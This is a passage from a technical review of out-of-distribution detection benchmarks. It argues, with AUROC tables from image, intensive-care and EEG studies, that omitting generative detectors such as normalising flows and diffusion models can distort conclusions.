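However, that argument applies mainly to raw likelihood. The generative papers that Zhang and colleagues list as missing include the complexity correction by Serrà and colleagues, which works well on SVHN but fails on some other dataset pairs. A standard benchmark would have been a good place to test it. Zhang and colleagues gave no figures to support their claim that generative methods are less competitive.

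The benchmark included classifier-based methods even when their results were weak. In version 1.5, GradNorm, a score based on gradients, had an AUROC of 0.549 on near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. RankFeat, which alters the feature matrix, scored well below chance on far-OOD sets for ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), with an AUROC of 0.382. Including such methods is useful because a method that fails on one dataset may work on another. GradNorm, for instance, reached about 0.90 on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

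### Training cost and ImageNet scale

Yang and colleagues note in their survey that flows are computationally demanding because they keep every dimension of the input, and that energy-based models are demanding because training requires sampling. They also describe pixel-level reconstruction as unpopular because it takes a lot of computation to train.

But the first OpenOOD included other slow methods. On CIFAR-100, VOS, which trains a classifier with artificial outliers, took 34,453 seconds, or about 9.6 hours. MSP took 77 seconds, excluding classifier training. PatchCore, an anomaly detector, has no results on eight of the nine benchmarks because it ran for more than 48 hours, yet Yang and colleagues kept it in the table. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train a flow-matching model on images of similar size. The hardware differed, but that time is of the same order as the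 running times of methods OpenOOD included.

Scoring time is a bigger obstacle at ImageNet scale. Bomatter and colleagues needed 0.36 seconds to compute the likelihood of one 32×32 image. At that speed, the 45,000 ID test images in the ImageNet-1K benchmark would take 4.5 hours, and the 49,000 images in SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets, would take nearly five more. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224×224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels, so scoring would probably take much longer in practice.

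This is a good reason to leave a generative detector out of the ImageNet benchmark, but it doesn't apply to the CIFAR benchmarks. Version 1.5 already includes methods without ImageNet results. Zhang and colleagues left OpenGAN out of the ImageNet-1K test because it hadn't worked at that scale and would have needed substantial changes. They didn't run CSI, VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K because they lacked the computing power. They still reported CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results for all four methods, and they could have treated a flow the same way.

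One kind of likelihood does now work at ImageNet scale. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of pretrained networks, using ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. The method needs no ID labels if the feature network was trained without them. With DINOv2 features, its average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.932, compared with 0.931 for nearest neighbour. With features from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the averages were 0.638 and 0.666 respectively.

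These results answer the objection about scale for feature densities, but not for models of raw images. The 12 minutes don't include training the feature network, and the results depended largely on the quality of its features. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Generative models of raw images can be trained on ImageNet, but the Diffusion Transformer that Li and colleagues tested was a poor detector.

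Adding a new type of method to a benchmark also takes careful work, because a poor implementation can give misleading results. MCD, which trains two classifier branches to disagree on outliers, had an AUROC of 0.257 on near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 in the first OpenOOD and 0.910 in version 1.5. Yang and colleagues had warned that MCD wasn't tuned for the outlier data they supplied, which contained some ID classes. Version 1.5 supplied cleaner outliers. A hastily added flow could have scored poorly for similar reasons, and readers might have taken its score as evidence against flows in general.

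### The focus on semantic shift

Generative detectors may also have been left out because flows seem poorly suited to detecting new classes. This is an inference, since neither OpenOOD paper gives that reason. Yang and colleagues wrote in the first version that, for most tasks, "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, so a detector should respond to new classes and ignore changes in appearance. The survey describes flows as sensitive only to low-level features.

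This reasoning is strongest for near-OOD tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so a detector can make little use of differences in how the images were gathered or processed. Elflein and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's energy score beat all the flows and energy-based models they tested on this pair.

The far-OOD tests for CIFAR-10 include MNIST digits and Textures, and version 1.5 added SVHN, the dataset that has received the most attention in work on generative detectors. These sets contain new classes and also look very different from the training images, so a detector can do well without recognising what an image shows, as DRAEM did.

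The focus also doesn't suit every use, and the survey acknowledges medical scans as one exception. OpenOOD's code repository includes a benchmark of chest X-rays, with CT scans and bone X-rays as near-OOD images. But the repository's guide, OpenOOD (2022), says that version 1.5 concentrates on the four CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks.

### The same choice in other benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have applied the post-hoc approach to other kinds of data, for different reasons. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) tested eight types of post-hoc method on 13 collections of time series, such as sensor readings and recorded hand movements. They trained classifiers on half the classes in each collection and used the other half as OOD data. They did this to make the test harder, since a detector could easily tell apart data from different collections, such as brain recordings and industrial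 sensor readings.

Gungor and colleagues say that their methods cover the classification-based, distance-based and density-based categories, but the density-based methods model a classifier's features, not the series themselves. The researchers don't directly explain why they left out generative models of the series. They come closest when they criticize an earlier detector, seasonal ratio scoring, saying that its need for an additional variational autoencoder and its slow preprocessing step raise concerns about scalability and efficiency.

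For some of the datasets, compute is not a convincing reason to leave generative models out. Each series in PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, has only 16 numbers, and there are 7,494 training series. Fitting a flow to half of these would take little compute. PEMS-SF is much less promising, with 138,672 numbers per series and only 267 training series. A generative model might well fail there, but more because of the lack of data than the compute required.

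Most of the eight types did poorly. The best modelled the features of each class, for example by measuring how well a few main directions of variation could reconstruct them. This gives some reason to try other density models on time series, though it doesn't show that a model of the raw series would work. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls *TS-OOD* the first benchmark of its kind. It criticises the benchmark for using only class splits within a dataset and having no outlier data for training, but doesn't mention the lack of generative models in it.

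Krumpl and colleagues, who ran 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers in January 2026, say they chose post-hoc methods because these work with any model, preserve its accuracy and scale to large deployments where retraining is too expensive. They compare post-hoc methods only with "training-based" methods, which change how the classifier is trained. A separate generative model also works with any classifier and preserves its accuracy, so expense is the only one of these reasons that counts against it.

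Their research question better justifies leaving out generative detectors. They asked how a classifier's training recipe affects detection, and a flow trained on the images would give the same scores whatever the recipe. Including one would have given a fixed reference point for the 56 classifiers, but it would not have helped answer the question.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) also applied the post-hoc approach to materials science in *MOOD*. They tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that predict material properties, such as stiffness or refractive index. For OOD data, they used groups of materials withheld from training, such as nitrides or crystals with cubic symmetry. Across 264 combinations of task, network and withheld group, the best detector had a mean AUROC of only 0.531.

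Yu and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure how much information about unfamiliar materials they could recover from a trained network's features. They note that this approach matches most of the post-hoc literature and the common practice of reusing one trained network for several tasks. Their benchmark included density modeling of those features, and a Real NVP flow had a mean AUROC of 0.520, close to the best result. It did not include any generative model of the materials themselves.

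That omission could matter here because the features often seem to lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD materials. Even a linear rule fitted with the correct ID and OOD labels had a mean AUROC of only 0.543. Six of the 15 ways of grouping the materials use chemical composition, which a model of the raw inputs could use directly even if the network's features had lost it. Nobody has tested such a model on *MOOD*. The model might also flag materials that the network handles well, since the network's errors were larger on the withheld group in only 153 of the 264 combinations.

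## Results when both kinds of detector are tested together

Few studies have run classifier-based and generative detectors on the same data. They cover photographs, hospital records and recordings of brain activity, and neither kind of detector is consistently better. In the photograph studies, the density model is fitted to a network's features instead of the images, so the results are only weak evidence about flows trained on pixels.

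### Densities of image features

A feature density is a likelihood score for the feature vector h that a trained network computes from an image:

S(x) = −log p(h).

The Mahalanobis score models features with Gaussians. A normalising flow or a diffusion model can also fit features whose distribution is curved or split into several parts, but it requires training.

Feature densities share properties with both kinds of detector. They can model familiar inputs without labels, as a flow on pixels does, but they can use only the information the network has kept, which is also true of a post-hoc score. Even a flexible density model can't identify in advance which feature directions will matter. For the ImageNet vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, directions irrelevant to the OOD dataset accounted for nearly all of the avoidable error in the Mahalanobis score.

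Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) published an early detailed study, *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. They trained Glow flows on the features of already trained classifiers and compared the flows with MSP, ODIN, the energy score and, on ImageNet, ReAct. The table gives AUROCs.

| ID data and network | OOD data | Best post-hoc score tested | Flow on features |
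|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Textures | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 0.964 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | Places | 0.919 | 0.725 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | Textures | 0.855 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | iNaturalist | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | Places | 0.803 | 0.770 |

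The flow did best on SVHN and Textures, which look least like the training images. With ResNet-50, it did worse than even MSP on iNaturalist and Places. Cook and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all existing ones on far-OOD data, but they didn't compare it with the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores, which also use the features. Some of the gain on Textures may come from using the features rather than from modelling them with a flow.

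Scaling every feature vector to length 1, one of two choices that made a large difference, raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.577 to 0.859. Images that a classifier labels confidently tend to have long feature vectors. A flow trained on unscaled features can assign low probability to an unusually long vector, so it may flag a clear photograph of a cat as out-of-distribution.

The other choice was to stop training after one epoch. In one run, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.961 after the first epoch and 0.844 after 1,000, because further training also made the SVHN features more likely. The best stopping point came long before the fit to held-out ID data began to worsen, so a practitioner couldn't have found it from ID data.

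### The same features as OpenOOD

Järve and colleagues tested a feature density against stronger competitors. Using OpenOOD's datasets and trained ResNet-18 classifiers, they fitted a diffusion model to the 512 features of each training image. They compared this density with six post-hoc scores that had ranked highly in OpenOOD and used no outlier data. The table gives average AUROCs. "Noise density" is the density at the endpoint of the path from features to noise, without the divergence term.

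| ID dataset | OOD group | Best of six post-hoc scores | Likelihood | Noise density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.906 (nearest neighbour) | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.935 (ViM) | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.811 (maximum logit) | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.829 (RMDS) | 0.794 | 0.781 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.837 (MSP with a fitted temperature) | 0.522 | 0.591 |
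| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.939 (ASH) | 0.638 | 0.711 |

ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the likelihood has an average AUROC of 0.865 in the results table, and a plot for one trained model gives 0.869. Nearest neighbour reached 0.897 on the same pair. With the datasets swapped, the likelihood reached 0.731 and the maximum logit 0.792. The likelihood was three to six percentage points behind the best post-hoc score on these pairs, but it was far ahead of ASH on the first pair, where ASH reached 0.741.

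The gain is clearest on SVHN, where the likelihood of CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of 0.933, while the flow-matching model that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pixels had 0.105. This supports the idea that the reversal comes from modelling pixels. But ViM reached 0.945 on SVHN without a diffusion model, so a density may not be the best use of the features. The diffusion model also took over three hours to train for each CIFAR dataset.

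Järve and colleagues describe their results as mostly comparable to the leading methods. That is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet-200, where the likelihood did little better than chance on near-OOD images. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, and their tests with simpler densities fit that explanation. A single Gaussian that treats the features as independent reached 0.709 on near-OOD ImageNet-200, so the features contained useful information that the diffusion model did not capture. On near-OOD CIFAR-10, the same kind of Gaussian reached only 0.692, well below the diffusion model.

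They also proposed a score that performed better on ImageNet-200, with 0.809 on near-OOD images and 0.857 on far-OOD images. It takes the classifier's five most likely classes and measures the diffusion model's error in removing noise from the features when conditioned on each class. It then applies a softmax to the five negated errors and takes the largest value. This measures how clearly one class fits better than the others, which is closer to a confidence score than to a density, so its success is not evidence that likelihood works on ImageNet-200.

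### Six ImageNet classifiers

The results mentioned earlier from Ding and colleagues used networks trained without labels. Ding and colleagues also fitted diffusion models to the features of six supervised classifiers. One version of these models uses no labels, and the other takes the classifier's predicted class as an extra input. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet-1K as ID, averaged over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

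| Network | MSP | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Density without labels | Density with predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| Swin | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| DeiT | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| RepVGG | 0.781 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.780 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| BiT | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

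On ViT, the density with the predicted class had the highest average of all the methods tested, though it beat ViM by only about 0.001. On the other five networks, both nearest neighbour and ViM did better. The density beat MSP by four to seven points on all six networks, so it would look like a clear advance if MSP were the only baseline, but the results for ViM make it look unnecessary on most networks.

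Ding and colleagues suggest that the density did poorly on the convolutional networks (RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT) because their feature vectors are longer, with 2,048 or 2,560 numbers compared with 768 for ViT. But DeiT also has 768, and the density did poorly there too. The paper lists ImageNet-21K as the pretraining data for all six networks, so that data may have included some of the "new" objects. This matters less for comparisons between methods on the same network.

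The medical test had no class labels, so scores based on logits weren't available. The ID data were microscope images of tissue without tumours, and the OOD data were images with tumours. The choice of features affected AUROC much more than the choice of detector. With features from Uni, a network trained on tissue images, the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 and nearest neighbour had 0.884. With another network trained on tissue images, nearest neighbour had 0.853 and the diffusion likelihood had 0.815. With a network trained on ordinary photographs, both had about 0.61.

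The results of these studies conflict on whether a better density model makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues varied the depth, learning rate and training time of their diffusion models on DINOv2 features. The models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ID features were better at OOD detection. Cook and colleagues found the opposite while training their flow, and their flows with better density estimates weren't consistently better detectors. The experiments used different networks and density models, so each finding may hold in its own setup, but it isn't clear which would apply to a new network.

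### Intensive-care records

Tables of patient measurements allow a more direct comparison because density models can work on the raw inputs without modeling thousands of pixels. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared seven density-based detectors with 17 post-hoc scores on two collections of intensive-care records, which after filtering covered 54,826 patients (eICU) and 18,180 patients (MIMIC-IV). The post-hoc scores used classifiers that predict in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of data.

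The study uses "density-based" loosely. The seven detectors include a normalising flow and a variational autoencoder, but also an ordinary autoencoder, which does not define a likelihood. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours. Probabilistic PCA fits a Gaussian that varies mostly along a few directions.

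The researchers created OOD data in three ways. In the far-OOD tests, they trained on one collection and tested on the other. In the near-OOD tests, they trained on one group of patients, such as those over 70 or those in a cardiac unit, and treated the remaining patients as OOD. In the artificial tests, they multiplied one measurement in each ID record by 10, 100 or 1,000, and averaged the results over 100 choices of measurement. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors.

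| Detector | eICU as ID, MIMIC-IV as OOD | MIMIC-IV as ID, eICU as OOD | Other ethnicities (eICU) | Other care units (MIMIC-IV) | One value ×10 (eICU) | One value ×1,000 (eICU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.318 | 0.702 | 0.877 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.554 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.899 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.591 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.897 |
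| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.844 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.584 | 0.740 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| MSP, fully connected network | 0.512 | 0.134 | 0.471 | 0.660 | 0.405 | 0.142 |
| MSP, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.513 | 0.650 | 0.494 | 0.168 |
| MSP, transformer | 0.743 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.776 | 0.509 | 0.713 |

On the far-OOD tests, the best density models on raw inputs and the Mahalanobis score on ResNet features did about equally well. The density models did clearly better when one value was multiplied by 10, but the Mahalanobis score matched them when it was multiplied by 1,000. On the care-unit test, the variational autoencoder scored 0.797 and ViM on the transformer scored 0.794. When African American patients were ID and the others were OOD, several scores based on the fully connected network's logits reached about 0.57, while no density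 model scored above 0.502.

In most tests that split patients by age or sex, every detector had an AUROC near 0.5. This is to be expected, since the measurements of a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old may be almost the same.

Logit scores on the two simpler networks often ranked the OOD records as the most familiar. To see how this can happen, suppose that a classifier's two logits differ by half of some measurement. A value of 2 gives a difference of 1 and a top probability of 0.731. If someone enters 20 by mistake, the difference becomes 10 and the top probability rises to 0.99995. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plotted the confidence of all three kinds of network on two-dimensional data. Confidence increased with distance from the training data for the fully connected network and the ResNet, but for the transformer it increased in some directions and decreased in others.

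The normalising flow had the most uneven results of any detector in the table, although the paper includes it among the detectors with consistently good performance. It separated MIMIC-IV from eICU perfectly, but it ranked patients from other care units as more familiar than those from the unit it was trained on. Such reversals are therefore not limited to images, and the pixel-based explanations for SVHN can't account for this one.

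Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that post-hoc scores can compete with density-based ones. The post-hoc scores that did so most consistently, such as the Mahalanobis score, nearest neighbour and ViM, measure how unusual a patient's features are, which is similar to how the successful density-based detectors work. Scores based on confidence in the predicted label often performed poorly.

The near-perfect far-OOD results may overstate how well the detectors would detect unusual patients. The inputs include how many times staff recorded each measurement, so a detector might respond to a hospital's recording habits instead of its patients' condition. The study also measures the accuracy of mortality predictions only on ID patients, so it can't show whether missing an OOD patient would have led to a wrong prediction.

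### Altered EEG recordings

Bomatter and Gouk used a more controlled design to test both kinds of detector on EEG recordings. Their benchmark also compares Signal in the Noise with classifier-based scores. Bomatter and colleagues had compared the method only with other generative scores when they introduced it.

The main dataset, TUAB, has recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists have labelled as normal or abnormal. The researchers cut them into two-second segments from 19 electrodes, sampled 100 times per second. Each segment therefore has 3,800 numbers, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. They treated the original test segments as ID and altered copies of the same segments as OOD. They made five kinds of change:

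- **Sampling rate.** They resampled the signal at 125, 150 or 200 Hz and cropped it to the original number of samples. To a model that expects 100 Hz, the signal looks stretched and smooth.
- **Channel order.** They shuffled 10%, 50% or all of the electrodes, as if someone had plugged them into the wrong sockets.
- **Reference.** An EEG voltage is always measured relative to some other point, and they changed that point.
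- **High-pass filter.** They removed slow fluctuations, below 2, 4 or 8 Hz.
- **Low-pass filter.** They removed fast fluctuations, above 45, 30 or 15 Hz.

Because each segment is paired with its own altered copy, the two groups can't differ in patients, diagnoses or hospitals. The table gives AUROCs for the mildest and strongest versions of each change. The different references have no order of severity, so it shows two of the three.

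| Change | MSP | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Raw likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate, 125 Hz | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Sampling rate, 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Channels, 10% | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Channels, 100% | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
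| Reference, central electrode | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.851 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Reference, neighbouring electrodes | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass, 2 Hz | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.348 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| High-pass, 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Low-pass, 45 Hz | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
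| Low-pass, 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

MSP and the energy score were mostly near chance, and making a change stronger didn't reliably improve their results. The energy score got better at detecting the high-pass filter as it became stronger, but worse at detecting a changed sampling rate. ODIN's results were almost the same as MSP's. ASH did little better overall. Its best result, 0.719, was on the same reference change that MSP detected best.

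Signal in the Noise had the highest AUROC in every row. Typicality and DoSE also improved as most of the changes became stronger, but they did no better than chance on several mild changes and barely better than chance on the strongest high-pass filter. A benchmark with only those two generative scores would have shown a much smaller advantage over classifier-based scores.

Raw likelihood behaved as it does on images. The 15 Hz low-pass filter leaves a smooth signal, and nearly every filtered segment got a higher likelihood than the originals, for an AUROC of 0.016. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this here either, because likelihood ranks the reference changes correctly. Among the unaltered EEG segments, completely flat ones got the highest likelihoods and ones with large disturbances got the lowest, just as plain photographs score higher than detailed ones.

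The Mahalanobis score was better than the other classifier-based scores at detecting changes to the sampling rate, channel order and reference, but much worse than Signal in the Noise. The classifier's features therefore contained some information about these shifts that its label probabilities did not show. Under the high-pass filters, however, the Mahalanobis score fell below chance, which means that the filtered segments had features closer to the class averages than the originals did.

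Bomatter and Gouk repeated the tests on CAUEEG, which has recordings from 1,122 people, each labeled normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The overall pattern was the same, but Signal in the Noise no longer scored highest on every test. DoSE beat it on all three reference changes, on the strongest low-pass filter and on shuffles of half or all of the channels. The energy score beat it on the 2 Hz high-pass filter, by 0.640 to 0.606. The paper's text mentions only the reference and low-pass exceptions.

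### Refusing to label some recordings

A detector is useful in a clinic only if refusing the flagged recordings prevents mistakes. Bomatter and Gouk tested this on an equal mix of original TUAB segments and copies resampled at 200 Hz. They set Signal in the Noise to flag about 1% of ID segments. For the softmax rule, they converted MSP into an estimated chance of being right and refused any segment below 60%. Coverage is the share of segments that the system still labels. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

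| Rule for refusing | Coverage | Accuracy on labelled segments | Wrong labels per 1,000 segments received |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% | 325 |
| MSP | 89.2% | 69.3% | 274 |
| Signal in the Noise | 49.5% | 80.7% | 96 |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% | 69 |

The classifier was right on 80.5% of the original segments, so its accuracy on the resampled ones must have been about 54.5%, hardly better than guessing between two labels. MSP failed to filter out the resampled segments. The coverage figures imply that it accepted about 90% of them and 88% of the originals. Signal in the Noise accepted only about 0.5% of the resampled segments, which brought accuracy back to its normal level.

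The two rules work well together because they catch different mistakes. Using both gave 84.1% accuracy at 86.9% coverage on original segments alone. Accuracy was the same on the mixture because Signal in the Noise removed nearly all the resampled segments and MSP removed some of the ambiguous segments that remained.

Of the TUAB tests, resampling at 200 Hz most favours the argument that MSP can't protect against a shift. It gave MSP its lowest AUROC in the set, and Signal in the Noise detected the resampling almost perfectly. The rules also reject very different numbers of segments. A stricter MSP threshold might have raised accuracy above 69.3%, although it would have kept more resampled segments than original ones.

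The benefit also depends on how common altered segments are. If only 1% were altered, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of about 83.5% with MSP and 80.8% with Signal in the Noise. Used alone, Signal in the Noise is more accurate only when more than about 10% of the segments are altered. But a wrong setting would probably affect every recording from a machine, not a random 1%. MSP would then accept most of the machine's recordings, and the classifier would be right on about 55% of them. Signal in the Noise would refuse nearly all of the machine's recordings, and the clinic's staff would notice that something was wrong.

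### How far the EEG result reaches

Both of the paper's researchers helped develop Signal in the Noise, so independent tests would be valuable. They had already published the method for images, so they didn't design it around EEG. But three of the five changes alter how strongly the signal varies at different frequencies, and one of the method's two tests checks for unusual frequency patterns in the flow's noise. This overlap may have helped the method, although it also did well on changes to the channel order and reference.

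An ordinary quality check might detect known faults as well as the flow does. Software could compare a recording's frequency content with that of the training data, or read the sampling rate from the file. Bomatter and Gouk acknowledge that engineers can design checks for particular problems, but argue that a general detector is needed for problems nobody expects. Their benchmark doesn't include such a check, so it can't show how much the flow adds for known faults.

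All the changes in the main tests are covariate shifts, so the tests provide no evidence about new diseases or other new classes. Two smaller experiments used differences that the researchers hadn't created. In one, they trained the models on TUAB and tested them on CAUEEG. Signal in the Noise and DoSE hardly separated the two datasets, with AUROCs below 0.55. With the datasets swapped, they reached 0.740 and 0.703. It is unclear whether the low scores count as misses, because a TUAB patient could also have dementia, so CAUEEG recordings may resemble part of TUAB.

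In the other experiment, a classifier learned from one person's recordings to tell whether that person was imagining moving their left or right hand. The researchers then tested it on eight other people. Only Signal in the Noise clearly separated the original person from all eight. The classifier was considerably less accurate for six of them than for the original person, but more accurate for the other two, whom MSP ranked as the most familiar. Refusing these two would have been correct if the aim was to detect a new person, but unhelpful if it was to avoid mistakes. MSP also made a serious error by ranking someone for whom the classifier did worse than chance as the third most familiar.

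### Why classifier scores do better on OpenOOD

Bomatter and Gouk suggest that classifier-based scores did badly on EEG but do well on OpenOOD because leaderboards often allow training on OOD data, while their own setup doesn't. This can't explain much of the difference, because only four of the 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5 train on outliers. The post-hoc scores use OOD data only to tune settings such as ODIN's temperature. MSP, which has no settings to tune, still had an AUROC of 0.880 on near-OOD CIFAR-10. The six post-hoc scores that Järve and colleagues used for comparison didn't train on outliers either.

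They also suggest that benchmarks such as OpenOOD consist mostly of new classes, while the EEG tests change only how a recording looks. This is more plausible, since classifier training can teach a network to ignore differences that don't affect the label. Yet ImageNet classifiers do become less confident when an image's appearance changes. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, MSP ranked altered images of known classes about as unfamiliar as images of new classes. A change in appearance is therefore not enough by itself to make MSP fail.

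The EEG classifier's task may also matter. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the same number is used both to choose the label and to judge whether the input is unusual. ODIN ranks inputs by the same difference, apart from its small change to the input, which explains why it did no better than MSP. The classifier also mislabeled about a fifth of the original segments. A CIFAR-10 classifier is right about 95% of the time and usually confident, so a drop in confidence stands out more.

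The results on CAUEEG are only a partial test of this explanation, because its classifier has three classes, compared with two for TUAB and between 10 and 1,000 for the classifiers in OpenOOD. MSP did no better on CAUEEG than on TUAB, with AUROCs ranging from 0.281 to 0.557.

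## How leaving out one kind of detector changes a comparison

A benchmark without generative detectors can still rank the detectors it does test. Each AUROC depends only on one detector's own scores, so if nearest neighbour beats MSP, adding a flow to the table doesn't change that. The exception is a ranking by average position, which can change when a detector is added. Suppose detector A beats B on one dataset and loses to B on another, so both have an average rank of 1.5. If a flow then comes last on the first dataset and between B and A on the second, A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.5, which puts B ahead.

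The more serious mistake is to take "best in the benchmark" to mean "best available". Adding a detector can raise the highest AUROC in a table but can't lower it, so the highest value is only a lower bound on what is possible. If that value is low, the shift may be subtle, or none of the tested detectors may use the right information. The near-chance results on the materials benchmark *MOOD*, for example, don't show how well a model of the materials themselves would do.

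The omission also affects which research looks promising. Bomatter and Gouk cite a 2026 benchmark by Mulder and colleagues that tested several classifier-based detectors on EEG recordings of imagined movements and found them largely ineffective. Because the benchmark didn't test likelihood methods, readers can't conclude from it that unfamiliar EEG recordings are very hard to detect, or that researchers need better classifier scores.

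OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet have a related weakness, because they reflect how difficult each dataset was for the classifier-based detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested. Results from a generative detector might lead to a different grouping of the same datasets.

### The EEG results with and without generative detectors

The altered EEG recordings show how much the choice of detectors can matter. Bomatter and Gouk tested 15 conditions, three for each of five kinds of change, but didn't average the results. We calculated the averages below from their AUROCs, weighting every condition equally.

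| Score | Kind | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Classifier-based | 0.523 | 0.463 |
| ODIN | Classifier-based | 0.522 | 0.473 |
| Energy score | Classifier-based | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| ASH | Classifier-based | 0.547 | 0.551 |
| Mahalanobis | Classifier-based | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Raw likelihood | Generative | 0.522 | 0.507 |
| Typicality | Generative | 0.693 | 0.742 |
| DoSE | Generative | 0.709 | 0.836 |
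| Signal in the Noise | Generative | 0.903 | 0.911 |

If a benchmark on TUAB had included only the first four scores, ASH would have the highest average, at 0.547, and readers would naturally conclude that these changes are barely detectable. Adding the Mahalanobis score, which Bomatter and Gouk report separately, would raise the best average to 0.588 without changing that conclusion.

Suppose the benchmark added raw likelihood as its only generative detector. It would score 0.522, no better than MSP, and would require a second model. Readers would probably conclude that generative models don't help either. This could be more misleading than leaving out generative detectors, because the benchmark would appear to have tested both kinds of detector.

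Adding typicality, DoSE and Signal in the Noise overturns both conclusions by showing that the changes are detectable and that a generative model helps a great deal. All four generative scores use the same trained flow, so the gap of 0.381 between raw likelihood and Signal in the Noise comes entirely from what each detector computes from it.

Raw likelihood and MSP have almost the same average AUROC for different reasons. MSP is within 0.1 of chance in 13 of the 15 conditions, while the likelihood's AUROC ranges from 0.016 to 0.950. If we knew which way to rank the recordings in each condition, the likelihood would average 0.750 and MSP only 0.551. A practitioner doesn't know this, so raw likelihood is still a poor detector. But the flow clearly responds to many of the changes, which a researcher looking only at the averages would miss.

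The results on CAUEEG follow the same pattern, but Signal in the Noise leads DoSE by 0.075 instead of 0.194. This pattern therefore supports including several generative scores more strongly than it supports any particular one.

### When the omission may change little

Someone who already has a classifier and wants it to reject images from new classes may lose little by ignoring generative detectors. The standard test uses CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the new ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024), which introduced DiffPath, lists results on this pair for DiffPath and 13 other generative detectors. The highest AUROC is 0.830, for an energy-based model, and the next is 0.736. None of the diffusion-based detectors, including DiffPath, exceeds 0.615.

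Nearest neighbour reached 0.897 on the same pair in the tests by Järve and colleagues. The figures come from different experiments, but the gap is large enough that adding all these generative detectors would probably not have changed which detector scored highest.

Heng and colleagues suggest that a network trained with labels learns the fine details that distinguish its classes, and that these details also help it detect a new but similar class. A generative model is trained to model the whole image, and its training does not specifically reward learning those details. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results on CIFAR.

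They also compared DiffPath with four classifier-based scores on two of OpenOOD's near-OOD tests, and the results were mixed.

| ID dataset | DiffPath | Best of the four classifier-based scores |
|---|---|---|
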